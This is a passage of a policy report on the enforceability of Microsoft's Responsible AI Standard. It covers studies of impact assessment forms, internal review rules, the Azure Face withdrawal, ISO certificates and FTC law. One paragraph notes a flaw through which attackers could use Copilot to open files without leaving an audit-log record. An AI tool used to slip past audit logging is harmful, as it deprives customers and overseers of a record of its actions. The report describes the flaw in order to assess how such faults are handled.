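Few researchers have tested impact assessment forms. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, provided early evidence from a university course on AI and society. They divided 38 students into teams of three or four and gave each member a role: machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team had one 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, using a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a council of US federal technology officials. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot and half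 assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Among the 14 students who used Microsoft's template, average concern rose from 3.86 to 4.29.

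The forms also affected which problems the students noticed. Five users of Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody else did. The template has a question on stereotyping under Goal F3. Several students raised the effects on children after using the US form, the only one with a question about children. If people tend to find the harms that a form mentions, they may miss others.

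The numbers are only suggestive. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and because every student filled in a form, they couldn't tell whether an hour's discussion without one would have had similar effects.

The students' criticisms are more informative, and several apply to GovGPT. One student said the quality of a completed Microsoft template "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of the people filling it in. Others disliked having to choose "yes" or "no" for each Goal, or a single description of the role of humans when several might fit. One thought the template suited well-developed products better than ideas, which is a drawback for an assessment that comes so early.

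Some students also found Microsoft's template more useful for identifying harms than for finding ways to address them. But they had only the template, not the guide, which has a mitigation prompt for every Goal except A1 under accountability, transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety. The guide is less helpful for general-purpose systems, which students found difficult with all three forms. Under the guide, teams building a platform list "one or a few examples" of its uses, which leaves most possible uses unexamined.

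In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried to design a better form. They based it on the EU's AI Act and two other governance frameworks, and revised it with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. Another 13 people then judged a filled-in report about a meeting app and found it more complete than one with a conventional structure. The study didn't test whether teams using the new form build safer products.

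A better form may not help if the people filling it in don't care about the assessment. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had produced templates and training for responsible AI (RAI) and coached staff in using them, but most data scientists ignored the templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The organisation is unnamed and the templates were its own, so the findings don't show how Microsoft's teams behave.

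Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment using the fairness questions from Microsoft's template. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom had shown little commitment to responsible AI, and asked them to identify harms from their own projects. Everyone first worked on one fairness Goal, F2 or F3, without help, and six people left the harms section blank. For the other Goal, participants saw AI-generated stories about harms their own system might cause. Some got plain stories and others got "sticky" ones, written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, maintenance software neglects a lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee gets trapped inside.

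| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The differences in time and in new categories were statistically significant. Both kinds of story were about the same length, so extra reading is unlikely to explain the result. But listing more harms doesn't necessarily make an assessment better. An automated check also rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A researcher was present throughout, which may have made people try harder than they would at work.

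One participant, who worked on software that writes code, spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, the participant accepted that the software might work less well on code written by people who don't use English. The sticky stories made little difference to the five participants who already championed responsible AI. Nearly all of them thought carefully about harms whichever kind of story they read.

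## Whether the commitments can be enforced

Microsoft can enforce the Standard on its own teams, and its reviews have changed some products. Outsiders can check only part of that work. No regulator or customer appears to have a right to demand that Microsoft follow the Standard itself. However, a false public statement about it could break US consumer protection law.

### When a team misses its own criteria

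The strongest control in the 2022 text is the requirement that a team get approval before it starts development (A1.2). The text doesn't require another approval for later reviews of the Impact Assessment (A1.3).

What happens if the system later misses one of the team's own thresholds depends on the Goal:

| Requirement | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A3.7 | The evidence doesn't support an intended use | The team withdraws that use and tells customers, closes the gap, or discontinues the system |
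| A5.7 | People can't oversee or control the system well enough | The team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it |
| T1.6 | People can't interpret the outputs well enough | The team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it |
| RS1.8 | The system can't meet its reliability criteria | The team reassesses the intended uses and updates the documentation |
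| RS3.4 | The system fails the stricter criteria for a particular Sensitive Use | The Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed |
| RS3.6 | A released system no longer meets a target | The team consults its reviewers, then writes and carries out a plan to close the gap |

Suppose tests of HEROS, the invented hospital system, showed that nurses often failed to notice when they should override a prediction. A5.7 would require the team to consult its reviewers and, because HEROS is a Sensitive Use, the Office as well. The team might plan extra training for nurses while it redesigned the alerts. A5.7 would not stop the team from releasing HEROS in the meantime, and it does not require the plan to have a deadline. The Office could still block the release through its Sensitive Use review by requiring a successful test first.

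The Standard sets no consequence for some failures. Goal T3 requires a team to set criteria for telling people that they are dealing with AI, but it includes no step for a team that fails to meet them before release. Teams must escalate unresolved issues to the Office (RS3.9). The public text doesn't explain what the Office may do then, and it contains no penalty for a team that skips a requirement. Microsoft may cover both in internal rules.

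### What Microsoft's reviews have changed

Microsoft now reviews many products shortly before release as well as at the start of development. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, in addition to the Sensitive Use reviews. According to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the 2024 reviews covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of models. A council of senior executives meets quarterly to oversee the programme, and a board committee follows its progress.

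The 2026 report gives examples of testing that changed a product. The team behind MAI-Image-1, an image generator, found that it might depict children when a prompt only implied them, such as one about people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through a Sensitive Use review. Its team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission.

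These examples are weaker evidence that a review can stop a product. Microsoft chose them, and both products reached customers. In its chapter on release decisions, Microsoft doesn't say how many products reviewers refused or delayed. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because teams might drop doubtful projects before anyone had to refuse them. The chapter on Microsoft's use of other companies' applications contains one firm prohibition: deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed".

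Reviewers also depend on what teams tell them. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated process assigns requirements based on their answers. A mistake at this stage, like the doubtful answers in the GovGPT form, could make the review too light. Microsoft has added quality control to this step.

Whether Microsoft keeps its commitments also depends on staffing. It cut its Ethics and Society team in 2023, not long before publishing a set of promises to customers about responsible AI. In TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want us to be scared of AI*, Muskaan Saxena wrote that the cut gave her little confidence that Microsoft would keep those promises. The cut didn't breach any of the 87 published requirements, because none obliges Microsoft to employ a particular number of specialists. The Office of Responsible AI continued to operate, and it handled more Sensitive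 Use cases in the year to June 2026 than Microsoft had processed in the 18 months to January 2021.

### The Azure Face withdrawal

The best-known product change that Microsoft has linked to the Standard was to Azure Face, a cloud service that analyses images of faces. In June 2022 Microsoft said it was retiring the features that inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. It kept facial recognition but restricted it to "managed customers and partners" and to uses it had approved in advance. The restrictions would apply to existing customers after a transition period.

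Microsoft said it withdrew emotion recognition because experts disagree about what emotions are, inferences from faces may not hold across uses, regions and demographic groups, and the technology raises privacy concerns. The first two reasons closely follow Goal A3, which requires teams to document how well a model's output represents the intended concept and how far the model is likely to work beyond its data.

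Andrew McStay, who studies such technology, was only partly impressed. In Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, he wondered whether the withdrawal was "an easy win". The product was faulty and damaged Microsoft's reputation, so the company had little reason to keep it. McStay also noted that the promise was narrow, since the retirement applied only to Azure Face and Microsoft had ruled out only "open-ended API access", which lets outside developers build the technology into their own software. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which he considered much weaker than a promise to stop.

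McStay had reasons to think Microsoft was still interested in analysing emotions. A 2020 patent described a system for assessing meetings from signals such as facial expressions and physiological states. A project called AffectiveSpotlight picked out expressive audience members for the speaker in a video call. McStay wanted Microsoft to stop processing data about emotions across the company, with a possible exception for avatars that copy an expression without labelling or recording it.

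McStay acknowledged that he wasn't a Microsoft insider, and a patent doesn't prove that a company will sell a product. But his criticism points to a limit of Goal A3. The goal's fitness-for-purpose test can justify removing a product that doesn't work, but not one that reads emotions accurately, even if reading them would violate what McStay calls the right to mental integrity. Someone would have to raise that objection in a Sensitive Use review, under the human rights trigger, and the Standard doesn't specify what reviewers should decide.

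McStay did welcome Microsoft's attempt to give teams more concrete guidance. He wrote that values such as fairness sound good in presentations but mean little to developers or to people trying to hold companies to account.

### What outsiders can check

The Standard makes some of its results public by requiring teams to publish documentation for customers. Between January 2026 and the publication of that year's transparency report, Microsoft issued 20 new "cards" describing the capabilities and limitations of its applications and platforms. Researchers can test a product and compare their results with these documents. Koenecke and colleagues found the racial gap in speech recognition without using internal records.

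Microsoft does not appear to publish completed Impact Assessments for its own products, or any independent audit of its compliance with the Standard. The public can read the GovGPT form only because New Zealand's freedom of information law applies to the agency that filled it in.

The early Bing chatbot shows why those records matter. TechRadar said it had done "some very strange things" and accused Microsoft of releasing the technology before discussing how to protect users. Microsoft says it set up a joint safety board with OpenAI in 2021, and that the board used the Standard to help review advanced models, including GPT-4. Both accounts could be true, but without Bing's Impact Assessment and release criteria, an outsider can't tell whether the team missed a threshold, set it too low or never considered the problem.

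Outsiders can also report faults, but Microsoft investigates them itself. In one case, researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual record in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

### What the ISO certificates cover

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is the nearest thing to an outside audit. This is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat were first certified in March 2025. An independent auditor renewed the certificate in 2026 and found no failures to conform. The Polish technology site CentrumXP reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł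 kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* that eight Microsoft products were certified. Microsoft's Standard, by contrast, covers every AI system the company builds.

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* presents the ISO certificate as "additional assurance" that the company applies the Responsible AI Standard. This claim has some basis. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, says the company matched every control in an annex to the ISO standard with its existing practices for Copilot. But the matching starts from ISO's list, so the audit may not cover a Microsoft requirement that has no ISO equivalent.

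The certificate also concerns the management system more than the results for a particular product. It can show that Microsoft has a working process for assessing risks, but customers can't learn from it whether Copilot met a particular fairness threshold or whether that threshold was strict enough.

The same post also announced a certificate from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It combines the ISO certificate with questionnaires that Microsoft fills in and the Alliance publishes. The Alliance checks that the answers are complete, clear and show mature governance.

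### The human rights assessment

Shareholders have had some success in getting Microsoft to examine its conduct publicly. In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a resolution calling for an independent assessment of how the company's government contracts affected human rights. The order was particularly concerned about police surveillance and immigration enforcement. It withdrew the resolution after Microsoft agreed to commission the assessment.

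The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the review, and its report was published in June 2023. It concluded that Microsoft could at most be "directly linked" to harms arising from its cloud services. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, a company that contributes to a harm should help to remedy it, while one that is only linked to the harm should use its influence to prevent more.

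Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* called the results "extremely disappointing". Open MIC, which had helped develop the shareholders' resolution, objected that the assessors had overlooked UN guidance written for technology companies. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to a harm through how it designs, promotes or sells a product. But Open MIC supported the report's recommendations and agreed with its finding that a lack of transparency made it harder for Microsoft to speak credibly about human rights.

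The assessment covered sales to US law enforcement and immigration agencies and was not an audit of the Standard. It was also not fully independent of Microsoft, which chose the law firm and helped design the report's structure. Microsoft commissioned a second assessment on generative AI in 2024.

### The promises of July 2023

Microsoft (2023) made 14 voluntary commitments that July, as the White House was collecting pledges from leading AI companies. Several of them would make its internal work easier to check:

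- Experts independent of the product team would "red-team" high-risk systems before deployment, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.
- Microsoft would follow NIST's AI risk framework and confirm this in customer contracts.
- It would publish a transparency report every year.
- It would support a national register of high-risk AI systems, open to the public.

Another of Microsoft's public commitments repeats the intended outcomes of Goals RS1, RS2 and RS3 of its internal Standard almost word for word, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

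The company has kept at least one of these commitments, since the 2026 transparency report is its third. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Microsoft scored 22 out of 30 (73.3%), fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average was 53%.

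Microsoft missed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that a company gives such a team adequate resources or authority. It also missed the indicators on testing for every listed risk and on sharing non-public information with the government. A missed indicator means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that Microsoft broke a promise. Microsoft has since signed a memorandum with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similar to the agreements that earned OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information.

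Wang and colleagues also faulted the White House scheme itself for having no way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

### Could US law reach a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a claim, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

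The test can cover voluntary promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, a 2023 analysis by another law firm, Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges, including Microsoft's. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on ordinary people, so vague wording isn't a complete defence. US states have almost identical powers. But most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so courts have tested these arguments less often than the number of cases suggests.

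Some sentences in the Standard could count as factual claims. Goal A1, for example, reads "Microsoft AI systems are assessed using Impact Assessments." If Microsoft released a product without one, that sentence would be false. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and probably few of them have read the Standard. Microsoft could point to its "as-is" notice and to its description of the Standard as a "living document". Microsoft has also replaced the 2022 text, so its recent statements about how it reviews products would probably support a stronger case.

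The FTC has become more selective about AI cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the agency to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It concluded that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal.

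The agency still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. It finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as suitable for general use. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the model mainly to classify academic writing. A Transparency Note that exaggerated how well speech recognition works for Black speakers would raise a similar problem. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a team that skipped an internal step without misleading anyone.

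Even a successful case might not make Microsoft follow the Standard. The Workado order prohibits false, unsupported or misleading claims. A similar order against Microsoft could require it to stop claiming that it assesses every system, without requiring it to carry out the assessments.

Business customers might have another way to enforce the commitments if their contracts include the promised statement about the NIST framework. They would need to prove that Microsoft's practices did not match the framework, which could be difficult because it is voluntary and flexible. The dispute would also be about that framework rather than the Standard.

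Legislation can compel Microsoft more directly where it covers the same subjects as the Standard. Microsoft has published summaries of training data to comply with a California law, and a data summary and model card for MAI-Image-1 under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Authorities can enforce such laws regardless of Microsoft's own rules, but only for the duties the laws contain.
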